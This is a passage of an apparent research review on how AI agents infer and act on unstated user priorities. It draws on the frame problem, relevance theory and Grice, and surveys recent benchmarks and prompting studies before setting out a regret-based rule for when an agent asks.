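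Yang and colleagues' alternative is to state only the requirements that a model would otherwise miss. They used a search program to test subsets of the 19 stated requirements and keep the one that gave the best results on all 20. This improved the average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The program resembles RSA's speaker in using words only where they change what the listener will do. But the program can test the model's default behavior directly, while a principal has to guess it. The selected subset also suits only the model it was chosen for, so Yang and colleagues recommend rechecking every requirement, including the unstated ones, whenever the model changes.

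## How an agent decides which considerations to examine

A program can infer a user's preference about aisle seats from what the user leaves unsaid only if someone has already put aisle seats on its list of considerations. CLIPS started with every possible goal, and the models of flight preferences started with eight features. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis on a list but doesn't add new ones. Relevance theorists claim to explain more, because in their account hearers test interpretations in the order they come to mind, and they offer a reason why useful ones tend to come early.

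The Lisbon agent could look at a calendar, ten years of email, each airline's conditions, news of an airport strike and reports of a data breach at the obscure reseller. Any of these might change which ticket is right, but most won't, and the agent can't read everything before it buys.

### The frame problem

Philosophers know this difficulty as the *frame problem*, a name they borrowed from AI research. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the original problem in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it using two rules, one for how painting changes an object's colour and one for how moving changes its position. A program with only these rules can't conclude that an object painted blue is still blue after someone carries it into the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility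 that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules. Logicians have more or less solved this version by assuming that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of deciding which beliefs to reconsider when something changes. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to update its belief about where the cup is, and also its belief about where the spoon is if a spoon was resting in the cup. It can leave its beliefs about the teapot alone. A robot with as many beliefs as a person can't review them all each time it moves an arm. According to Fodor, its designer can't mark off in advance the beliefs that might need revising either, because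 anything could turn out to be relevant. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Which considerations are relevant depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, the important thing is that someone can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it is the bare shelf. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, since recognising the situation also requires judging which of its features matter, and that judgement depends on a wider situation. Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first had to think they were worth looking up. Similarly, an agent can find any message in its principal's email at once, but it first has to decide what to search for.

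### The exchange of 1996

Chiappe and Kukla (1996), in a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* commentary titled *Context selection and the frame problem*, argued that relevance theory does not solve this problem. People can draw on anything they know when they form a belief, and Chiappe and Kukla held that Sperber and Wilson's account of how a hearer selects a context presupposes an ability to find what is relevant. In the example of John and the bank, Peter understands Mary because he quickly thinks that someone who forgets to visit a bank may have no cash. He could have thought of bank holidays or the price of bank shares instead. If he thought of cash first *because* it was relevant, the theory presupposes the ability it was meant to explain.

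In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) replied that Chiappe and Kukla were right, but that nobody needs to solve the problem as Fodor posed it. Fodor's standard of rationality requires a thinker to use all the relevant evidence available, and no one does. Sperber and Wilson imagine someone cooking for Granny, who likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant famous for its osso bucco and complains of always getting kedgeree. The cook settles on osso bucco without thinking of Granny's earlier remark that good veal, which the dish requires, was impossible to find any more. Sperber and Wilson still consider this a reasonable way to choose dinner, because a sensible standard takes into account the effort of thinking as well as the benefit.

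A mind has to find enough of the relevant evidence without knowing beforehand where to look. Sperber and Wilson argue that a person should start with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, since of two equally informative facts, the one that takes less effort is by definition more relevant. This works because evolution and learning have connected ease with usefulness. People notice sudden noises more than constant ones and faces more than feet. Seeing a snake brings to mind what a person knows about snakes, and memory tends to keep together facts that are useful together.

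Sperber and Wilson also address Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. Several trains of thought compete for attention at any time, and the mind can put more effort into one that is producing more and more conclusions and drop one that has stopped producing them. It needs only a rough sense of whether a train of thought is becoming more productive. They acknowledge that such a mind will pursue many fruitless thoughts for too long and abandon some promising ones too early.

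Fodor made the problem look worse by inventing the concept of a *fridgeon*. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so someone who hears the fridge start could draw a new conclusion about every particle. Sperber and Wilson reply that people don't draw these conclusions because nothing further follows from them. By contrast, someone who knows that food is refrigerated can infer that it will keep longer and taste different. By the same test, an agent has more reason to think about where a passport scan will end up than about the typeface on the reseller's website.

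The reply explains how a creature with limited time could cope, but Chiappe and Kukla asked for more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected to arguments of this kind that pointing out people's limits doesn't establish where the boundary of their search lies, or why. Sperber and Wilson say evolution and learning set the boundary, but they have no theory of memory and leave the details to psychologists who study it. Relevance theory therefore explains why taking the easiest path is a good policy for a mind with a well-organised memory, but it predicts which consideration will come first only when combined with independent evidence about how that particular mind is organised.

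The Granny example is also less reassuring for a principal than for a cook, because a forgotten remark, like the one about veal, is the kind of thing a principal complains about afterwards. Sperber and Wilson distinguish understanding an utterance, where the speaker has led the hearer to expect a certain level of relevance, from thinking alone, which they compare to climbing a hill blindfold. An agent has that expectation to guide it when it works out what "for Tuesday's meeting" means, but not when it wonders whether anything is wrong with the reseller.

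### What comes to mind for a machine

Although language models did not evolve, training makes some thoughts more accessible to them than others. They learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up much of how people associate ideas. A model that reads a reseller's demand for a passport scan will readily produce a warning about identity theft, much as seeing a snake brings to mind a person's beliefs about snakes. To that extent, Sperber and Wilson's reply also applies to language models.

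Relevance theory applies less well to facts that are not in front of the model. A person notices some warnings without looking for them, such as a noise in the next room, while an agent usually sees only what it asks a tool to show it. People also seldom write down what they find obvious, so a model's training text may rarely mention the considerations they take most for granted. A person who ignores a snake may get hurt, but training teaches a model to look things up only if someone scores the consequences of not looking. A model's knowledge from training also stops at a certain date, so the answer it recalls most easily may be out of date.

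Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested whether models check for recent changes that a request doesn't mention. They wrote two requests about each of a set of recent deaths and departures from office. One request asked directly, for instance whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive (he died in March 2026). The other asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages, without naming anyone. All eight models could search the web. In nearly every configuration at high reasoning effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, they kept recommending people who had died, and accuracy with each model's own search tool was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort.

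In tests with a shared search tool that recorded every query, more than three quarters of the failures on deaths in 13 of the 15 configurations occurred because the model never checked whether the person was alive. Claude Opus 4.7 made no searches on 23% of the indirect requests about deaths, even at high effort. It had the lowest accuracy, but did almost as well as other models when it searched as often as they did.

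The drop was smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 points at high effort. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check these cases more readily because officeholders change routinely. This would fit Sperber and Wilson's view that minds learn from experience where new information is likely to matter, though the experiment did not test their theory. The figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary requests, because the researchers kept an indirect request for a given model only if that model, with search turned off, recommended the outdated person every time.

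### Facts on the phone that nobody checked

The facts in BlindToChange were on the public web, while those in *Implicit Intelligence*, by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter of the data company Labelbox, are on the user's own phone. The paper's 205 tasks cover four kinds of unstated requirement.

| Kind | Tasks | What the user asks for | What goes unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may need to get through |
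| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Archive old documents | Leave files that are awaiting legal review |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Take out the internal comments about pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up a video call, for a user with poor eyesight | Use larger text, high contrast and voice guidance |

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a written description of each app, its settings and its hidden rules. The agent receives the request and a list of apps and actions, and has up to 50 steps to look around and make changes. It can't ask the user anything. To pass, it has to meet every criterion on a checklist.

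In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earbuds so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the earbuds satisfies the literal request, but a stereo recording can send different sounds to each ear, so the agent should also turn on mono audio, which plays everything through both. The phone's audio balance is set to 0.85 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), so the agent has to move it close to 0.5, or whoever has the left earbud would hear much less. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to resume it.

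One successful agent did all this in eight steps. After connecting the earbuds, it opened the audio settings, saw both problems at once and fixed them. Across 11 models, 89% of attempts turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. The checklist may be too simple, because people who hear better in one ear sometimes shift the balance on purpose. A considerate agent would restore their setting afterwards, but the checklist does not require this.

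Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some of a task's criteria but not all, to find out why agents failed. One common fault was acting without checking first. In one case, a user asked for captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on in the phone's settings. A single check would have shown that the sound was going to an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. Agents missed this kind of check in 73% of the tasks that involved playing media on another device. When archiving old documents, 68% of agents never looked at the field that marked some files as awaiting legal review.

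Other failures had less to do with search. When asked to cut distractions while the user read, agents turned off the ocean sounds the user had been playing and didn't turn them back on afterwards. They knew about the sounds but didn't treat them as something the user wanted. An agent that exported a youth team's roster to a tournament organiser included the children's home addresses, which were in the file it was sending. The 156 cases can't show how common each fault is overall, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter focused on attempts where the agent could have found the missing information.

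Larger reasoning budgets did not reliably help. Six models' pass rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 points, well within the margin of error. This may be because an agent has to open a phone's settings to see them, however long it reasons.

The best pass rate, 48.3% by GPT-5.2 Pro, doesn't show how often agents fail in daily use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the tasks for difficulty. A program kept making each task harder until a model failed it or the program ran out of attempts. The researchers then kept a task only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on the task's checklist and at least one scored 100%. The pass rates are more useful for comparing models.

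Newer models have not clearly improved. On a leaderboard dated March 2026, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's company lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 53.2% at high reasoning effort. Two later models scored lower, Claude Opus 4.7 at 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 43.9%. The margins of error are about seven points either way, so the order is uncertain, and the list doesn't include any models released since. At standard effort, Opus 4.7 averaged 4.6 steps per task and Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6, which may mean that the later model explored less. But taking more steps isn't enough to succeed, since the small model Gemma 3n E4B averaged 5.1 and passed 4.9% of the tasks.

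The requirements in these tasks also come from the researchers' own idea of what users expect. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) avoids this by starting from what users of a map service did. It reconstructs each user's full need from a sequence of their actions, compares it with the original request, and keeps the factors that the request left out but the agent could have recovered.

Examining everything would not solve the problem either, because searching takes time. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), shopping agents had 100 steps to find a product. Average accuracy across seven models fell from 51.8% on requests with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% on those with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. Agents that searched deeply verified more requirements but ran out of steps more often. Claude Opus finished only 84.6% of its tasks.

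### Inferring the need before looking

An agent that can't examine everything could first guess what the user needs, then search based on that guess. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in *AURA*. In their example, a user asks "Where is Lin Wei?" about a café owner in a simulated town. The user may only want a location, but may also want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Everyone can see where people are and what they are doing, but the system has to use a lookup tool to learn whether someone is busy, what mood they are in, what they hope to do or what they believe about others.

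Before any lookup, a language model restates the literal question, lists what else the user might want to know, and estimates the gap between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap sets the maximum number of lookups. The system makes none if the gap is below 0.2, and the limit rises to one, two, three and then five with each further 0.2, though the main test capped it at three. The model also suggests which tools to use. For the question about Lin Wei, it estimated a gap of 0.6, which allowed three lookups. The system stopped after two, having learned that Lin Wei was busy, and added this to its answer.

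Li and colleagues wrote 100 questions, each with a hidden need, set in four scenes. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the hidden need.

| System | Average lookups | Hidden need met |
|---|---|---|
| Literal answer from visible facts | 0 | 0.223 |
| Chooses lookups while answering, without inferring the need first | 1.11 | 0.733 |
| Full AURA | 1.75 | 0.804 |
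| AURA's suggested tools, without its limit | 1.74 | 0.813 |
| AURA's limit, without its suggested tools | 1.20 | 0.827 |

Access to the tools accounts for most of the improvement over literal answers. Inferring the user's need first adds 0.071. Most of that gain comes from questions like the one about Lin Wei, where the wording gives no hint that the user cares whether somebody is free. When the user asked what one person believed about another, the wording already pointed to the right tool, and AURA did no better than the system without the inference. It did worse on questions that concealed a person's goal.

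The last row of the table matters most for the frame problem. AURA worked best when the language model decided only how many lookups to allow, and the system used the tools in an order fixed by the researchers. When the model suggested tools itself, it sometimes replaced the right one with a plausible but weaker one, such as listing the people nearby. The experiment therefore supports inferring whether to look, but leaves the choice of what to look at largely to the designers. AURA had only five tools to put in order, while an agent with access to its principal's email, files and the web has no such short list.

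Even the estimate of the gap is rough. Questions with larger gaps benefited less from AURA (the correlation was −0.33), though they should have benefited more if the gap measured the value of looking. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap works as a trigger for a lookup, not as an estimate of how much the lookup will help. The trigger also needs worked examples in the prompt. Without them, AURA's advantage on an earlier set of 25 questions fell from 0.163 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant.

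Eight people who compared AURA's answers with those of the system that skipped the inference rated AURA's significantly lower for factual accuracy, perhaps partly because its answers include claims that its lookups don't support. On plain factual questions, a system that used all eight available tools was also more accurate, scoring 0.766 against AURA's 0.696. But AURA made 82% fewer lookups, and on a set of privacy-sensitive questions it never used a forbidden tool, while the system that used every tool always did. A principal might reasonably prefer an agent that doesn't read private messages unnecessarily.

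Li and colleagues cite Grice and Rational Speech Acts as forerunners. They limit lookups according to their expected use, which resembles relevance theory's trade-off between effect and effort, though they did not set out to test the theory. The model they used is old, and they found no benefit on three existing benchmarks where the hidden facts were either already visible or inaccessible.

### Telling poor search from poor weighing

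An agent that leaves the balance at 0.85 may never have opened the audio settings, or it may have seen the number and thought nothing of it. In the first case it needs to look in more places, and in the second it needs a better idea of what people want. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of household planning, similarly notes that when a benchmark tests planning and exploration together, nobody can tell which of them failed. The benchmark removes exploration by revealing a hidden constraint whenever a proposed plan violates it.

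A more direct experiment would give the same agent three versions of each task.

| Version | What the agent receives | What the earbuds agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The request, with the facts available to look up | Nothing about the balance until it opens the settings |
| In view | The request and a long list of facts, with the important one unmarked | "Balance: 0.85" among dozens of other settings |
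| Stated | The request with the requirement spelled out | An instruction to make both earbuds equally loud |

Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time in the first version, 70% in the second and 95% in the third. Poor search then lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points and poor weighing by 25, and in the remaining 5% of cases it can't do the task even when told what is wanted. The list has to include many irrelevant facts, since showing the agent a single fact would be a hint. Some tasks should also include a striking fact that calls for no action. Otherwise an agent that changes every unusual setting would look like a good judge of what people want.

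The two faults are not fully independent, because an agent that doesn't see why the balance might matter has no reason to check it. Records of what each agent looked up in the first version would help distinguish them. If agents opened the settings and still left the balance alone, better search would not have fixed the problem.

Two existing studies come close to this design. Phukan and colleagues' direct questions show that a model can find a fact, but they also spare it from working out what the fact means for a recommendation. The difference between direct and indirect requests therefore combines failures to look up a fact with failures to apply it, and the study's search records are needed to separate the two. Li and colleagues' 25-question trial included a version that was given the tools each question called for. It scored 0.861, compared with 0.640 for the system that chose its own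 lookups without inferring what the user needed. That system fell 0.36 short of a perfect score, so better-chosen lookups would recover about 0.22 of the shortfall, or roughly three fifths. This probably overstates the part due to search, since the right choice of tools also reveals something about what the user wants.

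## Does giving a language model a theory of communication help?

An agent that opens the audio settings but leaves one earbud too quiet needs a better idea of what its user wants. One simple remedy is to describe a theory of communication in the agent's prompt and ask it to reason using that theory. Researchers disagree about whether this adds anything to a model that has already learned from human text.

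Those in favour argue that a model may not use what it learned in training. Its training data probably included a good deal about Grice, but the model may not apply his ideas when someone asks it to book a hotel. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) expected that a short outline of a theory would help a model recall and apply what it has learned. Reasoning from a theory is also easier to check. If the agent writes down why it judged a request incomplete, its principal can see where it went wrong.

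The opposing argument is that models don't need a theory of communication, just as people don't. People understood hints long before Grice explained how, and their writing gives models many examples to learn from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are better at interpreting words in context, and that some kinds of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples or on people's preferences) also help. If the argument is right, a summary of Grice is at best a reminder, and better models need it less.

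If a theory supplies something the model lacks, a correct theory should help more than a wrong one, and it should help both strong and weak models. If the theory only reminds the model to think about the speaker, any other reminder to do so should work about as well, and the benefit should shrink as models improve.

### Prompting with Grice and with relevance theory

Sato and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 520 multiple-choice questions from PragMega, a test of how well people or models understand English conversation. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage out. Other questions involve irony, metaphor, polite deception and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims.

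Each model answered the questions under several prompts. One contained only a request for the answer, and another added an instruction to think step by step first. A third summarised Grice's Cooperative Principle and maxims, and a fourth summarised relevance theory, including the balance between cognitive effects and processing effort. Both summaries came with an instruction to reason along those lines.

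| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Summary of Grice | Summary of relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| phi-4 | 78.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 60.4% |

Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the summary of Grice added between 4.8 and 10.2 percentage points, and the summary of relevance theory added between 1.2 and 9.2. The study's headline gain of 9.6 points is phi-4's improvement over answering without any reasoning. The Grice summary did better on four models and the relevance theory summary on two. For GPT-4o, the two differ by three questions out of 520. Sato and colleagues do not conclude that Grice's theory is better, and suspect that the models'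 training data contains more about it.

Reviewers of the study suggested that any impressive-sounding theory might have the same effect. Sato and colleagues therefore told the models to think in line with X-bar theory (a theory of sentence structure), computational complexity theory or graph theory. All three prompts did worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on every model.

They also made up two theories of communication. In "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics", an expression means whatever most people take it to mean. In "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", meaning depends on how far apart the speakers are, and anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. On every model, both did worse than the full summary of a real theory.

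But when GPT-4o was only told to think in line with a named theory, with no summary, it scored 90.2% with Gricean theory, 89.2% with relevance theory and 90.0% with the imaginary distance theory. The names may have helped only by signalling that the questions were about what speakers mean. Adding summaries of the real theories raised the score by about another four points, and this gain does seem to depend on their content.

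The improvement may depend on only a small part of what the summaries contain. The summary of Grice says that when the literal words don't fit, the speaker must mean something more or something different. The summary of relevance theory says that the literal meaning is only a clue to what the speaker intends. Sato and colleagues deliberately chose types of question that involve non-literal meanings, so this advice hinted at the answers. The hint would be especially useful for irony, where phi-4 improved most, from 67% with step-by-step reasoning to 90% with the summary of Grice.

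A plain sentence such as "The speaker may not mean this literally, so ask why they said it" might therefore have worked as well as either theory. The comparison with imaginary theories doesn't rule this out, because those theories would mislead a model that followed them. The test also had no group of questions with literal answers, so it couldn't show whether the summaries make models look for hidden meanings that aren't there.

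### Do the maxims themselves matter?

In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) come closer to separating Grice's maxims from the general advice to think about the speaker. They wrote a program that breaks Grice's account into steps and uses a language model for each. The model judges which expectations about the speaker a remark violates, proposes four things the speaker might mean, and matches these to the answer choices. In one question, someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex did in a talent show, and Betsy replies, "Danny's performance was excellent." The right answer is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance.

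The researchers ran the program with Grice's expectations, with similar ones in more everyday language, with irrelevant ones (such as that the answer is relevant to building a house), and with none. They compared each version with simply asking the model the question. Here are their estimates, converted into odds.

| Expectations in the program | Odds of a right answer, relative to asking directly |
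|---|---|
| Grice's | 2.1 times |
| Similar ones in everyday language | 1.8 times |
| None | 1.8 times |
| Irrelevant | 1.7 times |

Most of the improvement came from having the model propose several interpretations before choosing one. Grice's maxims increased the odds by only about another fifth.

These figures are averages over three models. The program helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-4o did no better with it than when asked directly. Sato and colleagues' summaries did help GPT-4o, even though the two studies took some of their questions from the same collection. The studies used the maxims differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit to stronger models looks less certain.

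The step that checked for violations was also unreliable. GPT-3.5 labeled nearly every maxim as violated, while people judging the same kinds of remarks were more reluctant to do so. Tsvilodub and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system may only need a good way of proposing interpretations, without checking maxims first. Relevance theory also does without maxims, but the researchers did not test whether its procedure works better.

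### Less room for improvement

A theory can add little to a stronger model's score on questions like these. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Chinese, and their English questions included 165 from PragMega. With a plain prompt and its built-in reasoning off or at a minimum, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5% across seven types of PragMega question. It scored at least 96% on each of the five types that Sato and colleagues used. The questions were selected differently, so this average isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 94.0%, but a summary of Grice could raise it by at most 2.5 points.

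Models have more room to improve on longer exchanges from television. On dialogue adapted from *The Big Bang Theory*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87% on remarks that break a maxim and 78% on humour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85% on PragMega's maxim questions but 65% on the television ones. Cao and colleagues tested a prompt asking models to consider what the speaker was thinking and intending before they answered, but did not test summaries of Grice or relevance theory. The prompt reduced the share of errors that were literal misreadings, while a prompt for ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Neither prompt consistently improved accuracy, so general advice to think about the speaker has a limited effect.

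*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a short preliminary comparison from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reaches the opposite conclusion about progress, that newer models are getting worse at this. One experiment measured how much less often people and models called statements false when they switched from a conversational reading to a literal one. The drop was about 7% for people, 3% for GPT-3.5, 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Opus 4 and zero for GPT-4.1.

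This is weak evidence of a decline. The differences are small, and they are in how readily a model switches between readings, not in how often it finds the right one. The account of a second experiment is also inconsistent. In the results section, GPT-4.1 did well and GPT-4o did not, but in the discussion, GPT-4o is the model that did well. No model in the comparison was given a theory to use, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether one would help.

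Models may still do badly when they have to use these skills in a joint task. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examines language models working together and reports failures in both speaking and listening. The listeners could sometimes recover, though, when their partner broke a maxim, for example by leaving out something important.

### Grice's maxims in a grid world

Saad and colleagues tested the maxims on the Lamoid, a GPT-4 agent that helps a person reach a gem in Doors, Keys & Gems, the grid world also used to test CLIPS. They wrote 55 instructions for 25 grids: 20 clear, 5 incomplete, 13 ambiguous, 11 impossible and 6 irrelevant. The agent was supposed to act on the clear and incomplete instructions and ask about the rest.

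Two versions of the Lamoid received the same description of the task and 14 worked examples. One version also received Grice's maxims, written as norms that instructions should follow. Before responding, it had to say which norm the instruction broke, if any, and its worked examples showed how to do this.

| | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (correct actions) | 95.27% | 74.73% |
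| Relevance of the response | 96.36% | 76.36% |
| Clarity of the response | 96.82% | 80.91% |
| Average length of the response | 228 characters | 401 characters |

In one example, the person asks, "Can you pass me the red keys?" The grid has three red keys, and two red doors stand between the person and one of the gems. The version with norms identified a breach of the maxim of Quantity, since the request left out the number of keys. It inferred that the person would need two keys to reach this gem and fetched the nearest two. The version without norms fetched only one.

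The number two had to be inferred, which seems like a success for the maxim of Quantity, but the person had asked for "keys", so fetching one was a mistake even on a literal reading. In another example, the person asks for "the red key" and there is only one. The version with norms found nothing wrong with the instruction and handed over the key for a door the person could reach. The other version planned to use it on a door behind another door. The instruction broke no maxim, so the better answer came from reading the map correctly, which Saad and colleagues acknowledge GPT-4 occasionally struggled to do.

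The comparison does not test relevance theory, because the prompts for both versions included it, along with other ideas about shared understanding. Saad and colleagues also describe the theory loosely. They say that people convey what is most relevant to their goal, so an agent should pick out the essential details.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the maxims, because the version with norms had an extra reasoning step and fuller worked examples. Plain labels such as "missing detail" and "impossible" might have helped as much as "Quantity violation" and "Quality violation". The researchers had used the same four faults to write the unclear instructions, so the labels were bound to fit. The first author did the scoring and could have told the versions apart by the line that named a violation. Scoring alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but the gap is better evidence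 that it helps to make an agent diagnose an instruction before acting than that Grice's theory helps.

The reported precision and recall imply that the agent recognised all five incomplete instructions but also wrongly diagnosed three of the 20 clear ones as incomplete.

### Worked examples and human players

The same group built a second agent, Tomcat, for the same grid world. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested it on 20 scenarios: eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. Unlike the first agent, Tomcat was also told how the principal had moved before speaking. Fifty-two students each played the agent's part in ten scenarios, with almost the same information that the simpler of Tomcat's two prompts gave it. The table shows how often Tomcat and the students identified the principal's goal.

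| | Plainer prompt | Seven worked examples and added rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |

The students identified the goal 80.38% of the time. With only 20 scenarios, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points. GPT-4o's improvement from 10 correct answers to 17 was the only statistically significant one in the table.

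This improvement can't be credited to a theory, because the two prompts differed in several ways. The plainer one had two worked problems, while the better one had seven examples with the reasoning written out. The better prompt also told the model to check each answer against the map, plan a short path, infer which gem the person wants even from an unclear request, and apply "theory of mind principles" (theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend). Only the last instruction mentions a theory, and nobody tested what it contributed.

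Saad and colleagues used Grice's maxims to design the unclear instructions, but Tomcat only had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. Even that label seems to have mattered little. GPT-4o with the better prompt mislabeled five of the eight clear instructions, according to the reported precision and accuracy, but still found the right goal in 17 of the 20 scenarios.

CLIPS, which has a built-in model of the speaker, did well on related problems, but the scores can't be used to rank the three systems. The Lamoid also had to deal with impossible and irrelevant requests, Tomcat had new instructions and a different selection of grids, and each study measured success differently.

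The tests of CLIPS and Tomcat do share one kind of problem, in which the principal asks for one red key but needs two. CLIPS fetched both because its planning program had worked out what the route required. In Tomcat's test, DeepSeek-R1 fetched only one with either prompt and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other. CLIPS therefore had an advantage that a summary of a theory wouldn't give a language model, since the summary contains no information about where the walls are.

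### Interpreting a request and honouring a priority

These tests mix the ability to work out what an utterance means with the ability to act on something the principal cares about but hasn't mentioned. PragMega tests only interpretation. The grid worlds also require action, but the principal usually leaves out a step towards a goal, such as getting a second key, rather than a preference about how to reach it.

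In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) tested whether people prefer answers that take implicature into account. Twenty-nine participants compared pairs of answers to the same message and preferred the "implicature-embedded" answer 67.6% of the time. But the models didn't have to infer anything to write those answers, because the researchers had told them whether the user wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling, and how to respond in each case. For the other answers, the models received only the message.

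In one example, someone whose plants keep dying asks for help starting a vegetable garden. People preferred an answer with clear steps to a repetitive list of options. The user had asked for guidance explicitly, so the example shows the value of a well-organised answer more than the value of understanding a hint. The models had to choose among the three kinds of intent themselves only in a separate experiment, where GPT-4o agreed with the human consensus on 80% of 30 messages. The preference study therefore suggests that knowing a user's intent improves the answer, but it doesn't show that a theory helps a model identify that intent.

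Better interpretation doesn't always lead to better action either. In Bila and colleagues' block-building game, three models from 2025 filled in missing colours and numbers well without being given any theory. The two speakers, Literal Lisa and Pragmatic Pia, left out details equally often, but only Pia's could be reliably inferred from context. Asked afterwards to compare the speakers, the models said Lisa left out details more often. GPT-5.1 was less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions, yet it never asked her a question when it had the chance. Choi and colleagues similarly found that models that knew "some" meant more than one still handed over a single object.

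A theory of communication helps even less when the agent has to look for a fact that the request doesn't hint at. Many of the agents in *Implicit Intelligence* archived files that were under legal review because they never checked the field that marked those files. "Archive old documents" breaks none of Grice's maxims, so checking the request against the maxims would not have led an agent to that field. Relevance theory could even discourage the search. In their summary, Sato and colleagues recommend getting the greatest effect for the least effort, which is sensible advice for interpreting a sentence, but an agent might take it as a reason to check fewer settings.

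The same limit applies to the Lisbon request. Grice's maxims can help an agent infer what the user wants regarding the arrival time, but not regarding the passport scan. If the agent assumes it can proceed whenever no maxim has been violated, it may upload the scan to the obscure reseller.

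## When to act on an inferred priority and when to ask

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its principal wants a refundable ticket. It can pay extra for one, buy the ordinary ticket or ask. Asking can prevent a wrong guess, but answering twenty questions about a flight could take the principal as much effort as booking it.

In both relevance theory and the Bayesian models, a question has to be worth the effort it takes, but the two differ over what would lead an agent to ask one. In relevance theory, a question is an utterance like any other, so it conveys a presumption that it is worth the principal's effort. "Would you like to arrive before the meeting starts?" isn't worth asking, because the answer is obvious. It could also mislead a principal who wonders why the agent is asking and concludes that no flight gets there in time. A question about refunds is worth answering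 if the principal can see that the answer will change which ticket the agent chooses.

But the comprehension procedure would prompt an agent to ask only when it can't settle on an interpretation. The agent can understand the request for the cheapest flight without considering refunds, so interpreting it gives the agent no reason to ask about them. A Bayesian agent can ask about any possible priority on its list, and should do so whenever the expected benefit of asking outweighs the burden.

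### Counting the cost of a mistake

*Regret* is how much worse off the principal ends up than if the agent had known what they wanted. Suppose asking causes 5 points of regret because of the interruption and the delay. Missing the meeting causes 200 points for a principal who cares about it, while booking a flight that arrives in time causes 20 for one who plans to join by phone. Going without an aisle seat causes 10 points if the principal wanted one, and paying for one causes 15 if they didn't. For a refundable ticket, the corresponding figures are 100 and 60. The probabilities for the meeting and the aisle seat come from the earlier calculation of what silence implies.

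| Priority | Probability that the principal has it | Expected regret from ignoring it | Expected regret from honouring it | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving before the meeting | 0.89 | 0.89 × 200 = 178 | 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 | 5 | Honour it |
| Aisle seat | 0.17 | 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 | 0.83 × 15 = 12.45 | 5 | Ignore it |
| Refundable ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 5 | Ask |

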